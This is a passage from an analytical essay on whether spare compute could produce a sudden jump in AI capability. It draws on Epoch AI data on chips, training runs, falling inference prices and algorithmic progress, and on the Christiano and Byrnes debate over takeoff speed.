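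The speed of scaling depends on how fast effective compute in the largest training run grows through better algorithms, cheaper hardware and higher spending. In Davidson's simple model, which includes only human investment, it grows about threefold a year on average, so a 10,000-fold increase would take about eight years. His full model adds AI systems that do a growing share of AI research and raise economic output, which cuts the time to five years with his preferred inputs. When he varied the uncertain inputs together, the median was about three years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5. He thought the step from there to superintelligence would probably take less than a year, mainly because so much AI labour would then be available to improve software.

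Spare compute matters most in the fastest cases. If the distance is only a factor of 100, developers could cover much of it by using a larger share of the world's chips for one training run. In 2023 Davidson estimated that this share could grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but that the room for growth would shrink to a factor of 10 to 100 by 2030. If all the AI chips in use at the end of 2025 had worked on one run for 90 days at 35% of their theoretical speed, they would have supplied about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is about 400 times the 10²⁶ FLOP that the largest runs have probably passed, so his estimate of how the room for growth would shrink looks about right.

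His growth rates now look too low. He assumed that the efficiency of algorithms would double every two to three years, while Whitfill and colleagues estimate that it grows 3.5-fold a year and Ho and colleagues estimate sixfold. He expected world spending on compute to double about every three years at first, and the compute bought per dollar to do the same, so total compute would grow 1.6-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

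Epoch AI also estimated that the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. Combined with the estimates for algorithms, this means that effective compute grew 18- to 30-fold a year. At that pace, developers would cover a factor of 10,000 in about three years, Davidson's median, even if AI did none of the research. Davidson thought full automation would require 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If the largest runs reached 10²⁶ FLOP around the start of 2025, developers would reach that amount between about 2029 and 2031, well before his median date of 2043. Those rates may not last, and the largest runs have not always produced the best models.

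Nobody can yet check the central forecast, because it concerns the time between two milestones and AI has not reached the second. The first is hard to date because there is no agreed way to measure what share of cognitive work AI could readily do. Faster growth in effective compute doesn't help date that milestone or show whether the two are really a factor of 10,000 apart. The model also leaves out data, which a developer with plenty of spare chips may lack.

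### Text and training tasks

Under the scaling law, ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much text, and a thousand times the compute calls for about 32 times as much. For the thousandfold increase, a developer that had used 15 trillion tokens, as Meta did for Llama 3, would need about 470 trillion.

Suppose instead that the developer has no more text and uses all the extra compute for a larger model. With a thousand times Chinchilla's compute, the corrected fit gives a loss of 1.900. A balanced run would reach the same loss with only about 36 times Chinchilla's compute. Even an infinitely large model trained on the same text would do no better than a balanced run with about 60 times Chinchilla's compute.

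The formula treats all tokens as equal, but text varies in quality. Besiroglu and colleagues cite research that found the best ratio of text to weights is lower when the text is of higher quality. A developer can therefore partly make up for a shortage of text by choosing it more carefully. It can also use spare compute to generate new training text with existing models.

Reinforcement learning uses tasks instead of text, and each task needs a way to tell whether the model succeeded. Programming problems with good tests are relatively easy to produce in large numbers. Running a research project is much harder to turn into a training task, because an expert may need days to judge the result. Extra chips let a model make more attempts at existing tasks, but they don't by themselves provide better ones. A capable new system could help write and check better tasks, which is one way that running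 more copies of it might make a larger training run worthwhile.

### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's models show that the largest training run isn't always the best use of compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, a very large model released in February 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. GPT-5 followed in August and was better at many useful tasks, even though it probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, ending the pattern of roughly 100-fold increases from one generation to the next.

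Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to a change in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. From about September 2024, new reinforcement learning methods for reasoning models made post-training much more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer using these methods could get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training matches one that previously took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

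On Ho and colleagues' benchmark scale, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09, slightly below o1-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model, and 0.56 below GPT-5. By their average figure for the effect of training compute, closing the gap with GPT-5 through a bigger run alone would have taken about 28 times GPT-4.5's training compute. Part of GPT-5's lead comes from longer thinking at the time of use rather than from better training. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer, a publication about AI, that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

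OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, the compute for experiments and perhaps the training data. A larger model takes longer to attempt each task, so experiments with it are slower and more expensive. Competitors were also gaining customers, and a smaller model was ready sooner.

A smaller model also takes less compute to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 tokens per weight is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training compute, and that many developers deliberately train small models on far more text. According to the corrected fit, Chinchilla's loss would have been only 0.005 higher with half the weights and twice the text, about the same increase as from losing a sixth of the training compute.

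Epoch AI expected GPT-5 to be an exception. When post-training was only 1% of training compute, OpenAI could increase it tenfold at little extra cost. Once post-training uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase makes the whole run more than five times as expensive, so a developer needs a much larger budget to get further gains from the same methods.

A run five times larger may therefore be a poor first choice for a developer with a new system and many spare chips. The developer could instead use the chips for experiments, producing training tasks and further reinforcement learning on its existing model. These might improve the system sooner than a new pre-training run, but the gains would depend on how good the tasks were and whether the developer had already found the best ways to use them.

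## How fast compute can be multiplied and costs can fall

Premise 3 is that a developer can turn spare compute into capability within weeks or months. Some ways of giving a system more compute are that fast, but others take years.

| Change | Time needed | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Chips already in use switch to a new system | Hours to days | Software, testing, and the chips' present users |
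| The same system gets more training | Weeks to months | The number of training steps and the length of each |
| The developer trains a new large model | Three months or more | Computing time, preparation and testing |
| Delivered chips go into a finished data centre | Weeks to about three months | Installation |
| Companies build power stations and chip factories | Years | Construction and manufacturing |

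### Moving chips to a new system

Copying a model takes very little time. A model with 10 trillion one-byte weights is a 10-terabyte file, which a link that carries 50 gigabytes per second can copy in 200 seconds. If every machine that has the file passes it on to another, the number of copies doubles each round, and ten rounds produce about 1,000 copies in a little over half an hour. A real network might take several times as long, which would still be less than a day.

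Other steps take longer. Anthropic rents chips designed by Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and engineers have to adapt a model's software to each kind. A careful developer would also test a powerful system before running thousands of copies. Even so, Chan and colleagues expect companies to use improved systems for research "almost immediately".

In Dean's scenario, a developer uses 6% of its compute to run AI researchers. If it raised that share to 44%, the share OpenAI used for inference in 2025, it would have about seven times as many AI researchers within days. If it used every chip this way, it would have 17 times as many, but no compute left to serve customers or run experiments.

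OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. It rose from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold increase. At that rate, a sevenfold increase takes 17 months. A developer could give an AI system either increase in a few days by moving chips to it from other work. It could do this only once, though, and a hundredfold increase would be possible only if the system had been running on less than 1% of the developer's chips.

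Renting a working data centre can also be quick, because the chips are already installed. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and part of a second site. xAI, now part of SpaceX, had been using Colossus 1, which had the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. But Anthropic probably already had the equivalent of at least a million H100s, so Colossus 1 added at most 30%, and the yearly bill was more than Anthropic had spent on compute in 2025.

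### Training the same model further

Developers can often improve a finished model with more reinforcement learning, without repeating the pre-training. Chan and colleagues say that doing this repeatedly might avoid the need for long training runs, but that it is unclear how much improvement it can produce.

Extra chips speed up this training only to a limited extent. In its simplest form, reinforcement learning runs in rounds, and in each round the model makes a batch of attempts before the developer adjusts its weights. If each attempt takes an hour, 1,000 rounds take about six weeks, however many chips the developer has. More chips allow more attempts in each round, which gives a clearer signal about what works. Developers can save some time by starting new attempts before the slowest old ones finish.

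The time each round of training takes matters more as systems take on longer tasks. If an attempt at a piece of research takes a day, 1,000 rounds run one after another take almost three years. A developer in a hurry would have to train on shorter tasks, get the model to learn more from each round, or run it faster.

### Training a new model

Current frontier training runs can take three months or more. The hypothetical developer could use all its chips to repeat its original 90-day run in 18 days, if the work divides well among them. A run with five times the compute would take 90 days, so the bigger model would be ready about two and a half months later than a replacement of the same size.

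Progress in hardware and methods helps explain why developers don't train for much longer than this. A run that starts early has more days before a given deadline, but it also starts with fewer chips and worse methods. Suppose that effective compute per day grows at a continuous rate *g* and that a run keeps the chips and methods it started with. A run of length *d* that ends on a fixed date then gets effective compute proportional to

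$$d \, e^{-gd}$$

which is highest when *d* = 1/*g*. If a developer's chips multiply fourfold a year and its training methods improve sixfold, as Ho and colleagues estimate, effective compute per day grows 24-fold a year. *g* is then 3.18 and the best length is just under four months. If methods improve only 3.5-fold a year, it is four and a half months. Both fit Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 for 90 to 165 days.

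The calculation is crude, because developers can change some of their methods during a run. But it suggests that three months is partly a choice, not a fixed requirement for building a better model. If methods improved ten times as fast, for example because AI systems were doing the research, the best length for a run would fall to less than three weeks. Training runs would then slow progress less than their current length suggests.

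The main training run takes up only part of the time between models. The developer also has to choose a design, prepare the data and fix whatever goes wrong, then train the model further to make it useful and test it. Extra chips speed up only some of this work.

The largest training runs do not seem to have grown very quickly in recent months. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The highest estimate listed by Our World in Data in December 2026 is 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for GPT-6 Astra, released that September. That is less than a twofold increase in 14 months, whereas the long-run trend of about fivefold a year would have produced more than a sixfold increase. However, about half the models in the database have no estimate, including many of the newest, so larger runs may be missing.

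### Chips, data centres and power

A developer that has moved all its chips and rented what it can must wait for new ones. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026). That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence for this isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between generations of chips.

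With steady growth at this pace, one month of sales adds about 8% to the computing power of all the AI chips ever sold, and three months add about 26%. Both are small compared with a sevenfold increase in a few days.

A single supplier can grow much faster for a while. Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped between its second and third fiscal quarters of 2026. Josh You estimates that the third quarter's shipments were equivalent to 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI's entire supply at the end of 2025. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the average chip was more powerful. But Broadcom can't keep doubling the computing power it ships every quarter if the whole industry runs short of parts. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, identify high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, as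 the bottleneck in making AI chips.

The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026). Capacity grew faster because running agents depends on memory and the links between chips as well as on arithmetic, and newer chips have improved in all of these. Epoch AI expects growth in capacity to slow.

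New chips also have to be installed in a data center. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months after delivery, and by late that year it took only weeks. These times assume that the building is finished and has power. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the power needs and hardware costs of leading AI supercomputers had both doubled every year. The largest in March 2025 was Colossus 1, which had 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts.

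Epoch AI's *AI chips* page describes SpaceX's Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking puts the power for its computing equipment at an estimated 946 megawatts, about three times what Colossus 1 needed 18 months earlier. If SpaceX installs the 1.4 million H100-equivalents it was planning for the site, a 90-day run at 35% of the chips' theoretical speed would provide about 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, four times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

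At recent rates of growth, these increases would take years:

| What grows | Recent growth | Time to grow 10-fold | Time to grow 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity to run agents worldwide | 4.6-fold a year | 1.5 years | 3.0 years |
| OpenAI's computing power | 4-fold a year | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | Doubles every 7 months | 1.9 years | 3.9 years |
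| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold a year | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
| Power needs of leading AI supercomputers | 2-fold a year | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |

The figure for the largest data centre comes from Epoch AI and covers the period since August 2024. The largest site's computing power has grown faster than its electricity needs because newer chips do more work per watt. If both trends continued for 3.9 years, the largest site would have 100 times the computing power of Colossus 2 and need about 14 gigawatts, roughly the output of 14 large nuclear reactors. No one could build such a site within a few months of a breakthrough.

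Limits on spending may also make the last column too optimistic. Companies' spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations during the third quarter. Epoch AI estimates that once the leading labs have absorbed most of the world's AI compute, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year to keep the labs' compute growing fourfold a year, which would be feasible only if AI were already greatly speeding up economic growth.

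None of these rates gives a tenfold increase within a year, so a fast jump in compute has to come almost entirely from chips that already exist.

### Falling prices

A developer can also run more copies if each one costs less. In March 2025, Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI reported that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions, for example, had fallen about 40-fold a year. The fastest declines covered only the most recent models, so it was unclear whether they would last.

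More recent data give a steadier average. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill had fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, since 2023. According to a summary by Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, this is about four times as fast as the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as the fall for lithium batteries.

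The price of a given level of AI performance can fall much faster than the average of 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, at about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for $0.0004 per question. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts the decline at roughly 725-fold. At the average rate, the price would have fallen about 47-fold in 18 months.

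Other methods give very different rates. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (2026) uses the measured cost of completing tasks and finds that a given level of capability costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses over 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models, adjusted for quality, and finds that prices fell by only about half in a year. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell.

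| Measure | Yearly price fall | Time to fall 10-fold | Time to fall 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-adjusted posted prices (Zhu) | 2-fold | 3.2 years | 6.3 years |
| Cheapest way to reach a fixed score (Roodman) | 13-fold | 11 months | 22 months |
| Cost per task at a fixed capability (CatalystNeuro) | 30-fold | 8 months | 16 months |
| Slowest case (Cottier and colleagues) | 9-fold | 13 months | 25 months |
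| Fastest case (Cottier and colleagues) | 900-fold | 4 months | 8 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the researchers measuring different things. Zhu's index covers advertised prices across the whole market, including those for old models that few well-informed customers would still choose. Roodman's measure tracks the price of the cheapest model that can reach a given score. This is more relevant to the compute overhang argument, since a developer can pick the cheapest model that is good enough.

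But models with the same benchmark score may not be equally capable. If a small model has seen the benchmark's questions during training, or its developer has trained it heavily on similar ones, it may match a larger model on that benchmark and do worse at everything else. Zhu found that removing benchmarks with signs of this problem barely changed the ranking of models but moved the price index by 0.49 log points a year, a large change for an index that was falling by 0.73. A several-hundredfold fall in the price of reaching a given score on one benchmark is therefore poor evidence that useful work has become that much cheaper.

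### Where the price falls come from

A lower price doesn't always mean that a developer can run more copies of an AI, because the developer may simply be accepting a smaller profit margin. If a company cuts its price from $10 to $5 while its costs stay at $4, customers pay half as much, but the company still needs as many chips as before to run each copy.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that the price of a given level of benchmark performance had fallen about 5- to 10-fold a year. To separate the causes, they looked only at models with public weights, because many companies sell access to these and competition keeps profit margins low. They also divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left a fall of about threefold a year, which they attributed to better algorithms.

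Hardware therefore accounts for a modest part of the fall in price. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, and Genewein and colleagues estimate about 50%. Combining either figure with the threefold gain from algorithms gives a 4- to 4.5-fold fall in price. If prices fell 5- to 10-fold in total, competition and everything else contributed a factor of between 1.1 and 2.6. These estimates are uncertain. In the discussion below *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, a forum post on the same question, its author reported that results for three more benchmarks were somewhat similar but much noisier.

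Hardware can also raise costs for a time, as it did when chip rental prices rose in 2026. Epoch AI expects a compute shortage to make access to the best models more expensive and to push ordinary users towards smaller ones.

Much of the gain that researchers attribute to algorithms comes from smaller models. In 2022 Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, scored above 60% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Two years later Microsoft's Phi-3-mini passed the same mark with 3.8 billion. Because the smaller model uses proportionally less compute per token, the same chips can in principle run about 142 times as many copies.

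Training compute fell by less than the compute needed to run a model. Google trained PaLM on 780 billion tokens, using about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while Microsoft trained Phi-3-mini on 3.3 trillion tokens, using about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. That is a 34-fold reduction, or nearly sixfold a year. The remaining fourfold drop in running compute came from training a small model on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Some of Phi-3-mini's training text was synthetic, and these figures exclude the compute other models used to write it.

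Ho and colleagues also estimate a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency for training in general, which means that efficiency doubles about every four and a half months. But estimates vary widely. Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of 3.5-fold a year means a doubling every six or seven months, and Epoch AI's range of 2- to 50-fold a year means a doubling time of anywhere from two months to a year.

Switching to a smaller model can very quickly increase the number of copies that run on the same chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that the AI chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 could run 30 to 60 million agents at once using Claude Fable 5, or 1.9 billion using DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is 32 to 63 times as many. A developer can make this switch in a day if a good enough small model already exists. If only its new system can do the job, the developer has to train a smaller model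 first.

### Algorithms that need a lot of compute

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found algorithmic gains that depend on scale. This is a good reason to doubt that a better algorithm saves the same share of compute on any machine. If it did, someone could find a few more good algorithms and run a very powerful AI on a small fixed stock of chips.

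An earlier estimate put the gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce it by training small models with and without the main improvements of those years. Their experiments accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding estimates from other research for improvements they had not tested still left the total below 100-fold.

Most of the missing gain came from improvements that work better at larger scale. The biggest was the change from the LSTM to the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 6,930-fold gain after allowing for this effect at the scale of recent large models. That figure depends on extending the trend far beyond their experiments, but it explains much more of the estimate than the small-scale results do.

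A 22,000-fold gain over 11 years is about 2.5-fold a year, which makes AI ten times more efficient in two and a half years. A 100-fold gain over the same period is only about 1.5-fold a year, so the same tenfold improvement takes five and a half years. Someone who had kept to small training runs throughout would have seen roughly the slower rate, even while using all the latest methods.

This counts heavily against the idea that superintelligence might soon run on a few ordinary computers, but it is much less reassuring about large developers. Their stock of chips may be fixed for a few months, but it is already enormous. If they find another algorithm that works best at large scale, they will get most of its benefit immediately.

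Past rates of algorithmic progress are a less reliable guide to progress on fixed hardware, because part of the measured gain came from using the transformer in ever larger training runs. If compute stopped growing, that part of the gain would stop too, and developers would need new ideas to keep the same pace. Those ideas might be harder to find, because an algorithm useful mainly at large scale can look unimpressive in a small experiment.

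### Chess on a 1994 computer

Chess offers a clearer historical case of new software on old machines. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with hundreds of custom chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Michael Hippke examined how slow a computer could be and still play at that level with modern software. He ran Stockfish, a leading chess program, with less and less computing time and compared the results with the speeds of older machines.

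Hippke estimated that Stockfish could match Kasparov, the 1997 champion, on a 100-megahertz 486-DX4, an ordinary personal computer processor from 1994. So a home computer could have beaten Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did, if anyone had known how to write the program. Better algorithms had the same effect as about a hundredfold increase in computing power, or roughly ten years of hardware progress.

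The surplus existed, but nobody could use it at the time. Programmers took about a quarter of a century to develop the better software, a gain of only around 20% a year. They also improved Stockfish by playing vast numbers of test games on much faster computers than any available in 1994. A programmer with only the old machine might never have found the same improvements. Chess therefore shows that hardware can be good enough long before the software is, but it doesn't support premise 3's claim that developers can exploit the surplus in weeks or months.

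Hippke also found that chess programs based on neural networks lost more strength on slow hardware than traditional ones did. This fits the results for transformers. Today's AI systems are also neural networks, so the traditional program's results on the 486 may overstate how well they would run on old machines.

### Cheaper access and a higher ceiling

CatalystNeuro distinguishes between new models doing things no earlier model could and existing capabilities becoming cheaper. Phrases such as "the price of intelligence" can obscure this difference. When the price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell 725-fold, many more people and programs could afford that level of performance, but the lower price did not directly enable any model to answer harder questions.

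Cheaper access can still help a developer raise a model's best performance, because the savings can buy more attempts or longer thinking. Under Ord's rule of thumb, 725 times the inference compute improves performance about as much as 100 times the pre-training compute, roughly the difference between one GPT generation and the next. But longer thinking helps only up to a point, which a small model may reach sooner than a large one. To raise the best performance across all kinds of work, a developer still needs a better model.

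The ceiling could also rise just because developers spend more on each task. If that explained most of the recent progress, the best systems would be getting more expensive, and there would be fewer copies of each new one. Anders Cairns Woodruff compared the costs of AI and human work in the 2026 reply to Ord and found little sign of this.

If the first expert-level system is unusually expensive to run, falling prices will probably not fix that within months. Suppose it needs 100 times as much compute per researcher-day as today's models. The cost would take almost two years to fall to today's level at Roodman's rate of 13-fold a year, and more than four years at the threefold a year that Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues attribute to algorithms. The price of o3's performance fell faster, possibly 100-fold in about a year. Even at that pace, the system would still be expensive for the first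 few months, and the developer would have to run it on whatever chips it could move or rent.

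## Whether weaker systems would use the spare compute first

Even if a developer can turn spare compute into capability within weeks or months, the jump will be large only if weaker predecessors have not already received the same boost (premise 4).

### Christiano's objection

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the best-known reason to doubt this premise. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that people usually work out how to build a slightly worse version of something before they can build the thing itself. ("Takeoff" usually means the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it.) A slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would still be extremely valuable, so somebody would build it and give it plenty of compute. If copying, speed and scale are easy ways to gain capability, developers will use them early to make up for what the weaker systems lack, leaving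 no large unused gain when human-level AI arrives.

Suppose a developer's models in three successive years produce 1, 2 and 4 units of research when run on a few chips, and using all the developer's spare compute multiplies a model's output by 100. If the developer uses the spare compute only for the third model, output goes from 1 to 2 to 400, a 200-fold jump in the last year. If it uses the spare compute for every model, output goes from 100 to 200 to 400, doubling each year.

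The smooth path has much more AI research in the first two years. Christiano summed this up as "slower takeoff means faster progress". When he and Yudkowsky discussed his essay in 2021, they mainly disagreed about the years before superintelligence, not the years after it. In a gradual takeoff, Christiano expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. That requires growth of about 19% a year, several times the present rate, so this early sign has not appeared. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

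Finnveden reached a similar conclusion about AI research from his estimate of how many copies of a system a training cluster could run. With so many copies, a system could be useful long before it matched a good researcher. He therefore expected many mediocre or specialised AIs to automate AI research before any single AI could do the whole job. The first human-level system would join a large AI workforce that had already done much of the easy work.

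This makes it hard to accept both premise 2 and premise 4. If thousands of copies of the new model would add a lot of capability, thousands of copies of last year's slightly weaker model should have added a lot too. If those copies added nothing because quantity can't replace quality, as in Tadepalli's example of first-year students and Alec Radford, then more copies of the new model may not add much either. Both premises can hold only if the new model crosses a threshold below which extra compute is nearly useless and above which it is very useful.

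### When extra compute can't rescue a weaker system

Such thresholds exist. In a comment below *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), its author, Steven Byrnes, considers a problem that takes 20 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 10% of the time will practically never solve it, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time will often succeed. The table adds some models in between and assumes that a computer can recognise a correct solution:

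| Chance of getting each step right | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| 50% | 1 in a million | 1% |
| 60% | 1 in 27,000 | 31% |
| 70% | 1 in 1,250 | Almost certain |
| 95% | 36% | Almost certain |

If models improve gradually, a developer that always makes 10,000 attempts will solve the problem with the 70% model. The 95% model will then solve it with less compute, but it won't solve anything new here. This illustrates Christiano's point. But if the best model goes straight from 10% to 95%, spare compute is worthless before the jump and very valuable after it, so premise 4 holds.

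Christiano's argument is less convincing for problems whose answers can't be reliably checked, because most of the weaker model's extra attempts are wasted. Some of the gain from extra compute may therefore come only with a model that is usually right.

### Byrnes's case for a sudden jump

Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, expects a jump much bigger than the one from 10% to 95%. His argument in *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025) starts with the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He describes it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm with about 100 million repeating units, which starts in a random state and learns from experience. Its design must be simple enough to fit in the genome, yet people with this design invented farming, science and rockets without anyone redesigning their brains for each task.

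So an algorithm that can do these things exists, but nobody has yet worked out how to write it as a program. Byrnes thinks language models lack what he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and will never reach superintelligence, whatever developers add to them. He does not argue for this in the post. If he is wrong, developers may reach superintelligence with language models before his alternative matters.

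He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train and run a human-level system, and that training would take a thousandth of the compute developers used for language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a thousandth would be about 2 × 10²² FLOP. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he treats the brain's computation as an upper limit and argues for lowering a standard estimate of it somewhat. He also argues that the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold at most about 100 billion bits of learned information after compression. That is 12.5 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of many gaming cards.

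If Byrnes is right, premise 1 holds, as it does in Shulman and Sandberg's late and sharp scenario, although developers bought the hardware for another purpose. OpenAI could run at least one human-level system on each of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents it had at the end of 2025. Byrnes expects the world to have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of these systems.

He also thinks that getting from the stage when this approach still seems irrelevant to superintelligence would take very little research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. The scenario *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for a comparable gap. He reasons that language models become useful early by imitating human text, while a system that can't do this must reach human understanding by itself. He compares this to DeepMind's AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to get to the level of a skilled human, but little more to make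 far better than any human.

In calendar time, he expects the transition to take between zero and two years. At the short end, a single training run could pass both human level and superintelligence, perhaps in the same week. Training would not hold things up for long either, because he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s for a couple of weeks. (At a typical 35% of their theoretical speed, ten H100s would need about two months for 2 × 10²² FLOP, so his guesses agree only roughly.)

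Early versions would also have few users, which matters most for premise 4. Runs this cheap don't need paying customers, and Byrnes thinks an engineer would do better to improve the system than to prepare it for sale. Developers might also hold it back for safety or ethical reasons. So nobody would have run a million copies of the previous version.

In response to Christiano's objection, Byrnes argues that if scale, speed and copying are too easy to be what holds progress back, something else must be holding it back. He asks people who expect a gradual takeoff to name an obstacle that lets the system do impressive things but keeps it below superintelligence for years, and he can't think of one himself. If researchers did get stuck, he adds, they could look for the missing tricks in some 100,000 existing papers about how the brain works.

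### Is there a slow bottleneck?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggests in a reply below *Foom & Doom 1* that the first working version of a capable AI might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, and that researchers would then take years to make it as efficient as the brain. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, someone will use a very large cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research.

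Compute estimates make this quite plausible. Another reply puts a human lifetime of brain computation at roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A system that needed a thousand times as much would take 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which is less than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, so a large developer could already train it. If efficiency then improved 3.5- to 6-fold a year, as researchers have estimated for language models, closing the thousandfold gap would take about four to five and a half years. Big data centres would make Byrnes's superintelligence more powerful, but they also make it easier to build a crude version early.

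But Byrnes expects the new approach to look worse than language models until it is almost finished, and labs that are short of compute have little reason to give a whole data centre to a method without results. A developer would therefore build Greenblatt's early version only if someone noticed the method's promise while it was still weak.

He thinks developers could make a weak version useful by combining it with language models or training it to imitate human text. Byrnes doubts that imitation would help. When a person hears something she doesn't understand, she asks what it means, while a language model learns to repeat it in similar contexts. If she had a habit of repeating it too, she would probably learn more slowly. This may be true of people, but it's a poor guide to which methods engineers can combine. Engineers have often got good results from systems that first imitate people and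 then learn by trial and error, such as reasoning models.

#### Many small discoveries or one big one

Another commenter suggests that the brain's algorithm may depend on around 20 separate innovations, each hard to discover. Evolution works by small changes that must each be useful, so an AI with only some of these innovations should already be worth something. It might be as capable as an unskilled worker, or very capable but extremely expensive. Researchers would then have a series of weaker systems to use before they found all the innovations.

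A reply compares this to copying a modern steam engine. Engineers developed it through a long series of cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies its parts in the wrong order may have nothing that works until the last part is added. Byrnes adds that a partial copy of the brain has to do something language models can't before anyone will call it impressive. Both replies are reasonable, but they show only that the pieces might not work together until the end. Byrnes's estimate of at most 30 person-years requires this to be almost certain.

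Another objection is that nobody has found an algorithm much better than those developers already use. One commenter says that RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, which have quite different internal designs from the transformer, match its performance without substantially exceeding it. He concludes that most gains come from scale, not from a secret in the design. However, developers train all of these models on much the same text to predict the next token. Their similar results suggest a limit on what that kind of training can achieve, but are weak evidence about an algorithm that learns in another way.

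A commenter who has worked on models of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, thinks that the cortex may do roughly what a transformer does and that language models lack something like the parts beneath it. If so, developers could add the missing piece to language models they already had and test it there. The result would probably look more like another round of improvement than a new kind of system.

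#### How long language models took to improve

In July 2026 Byrnes added a note to his post about the idea that a new approach needs years of accumulated improvements. The note points to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which he published that February. There he estimates that, apart from the transformer and well-chosen training settings, changes to the core learning algorithm have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. He relies partly on the finding that some algorithmic gains grow with scale, which can make an old discovery look like steady new progress.

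He checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, while training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests the following split:

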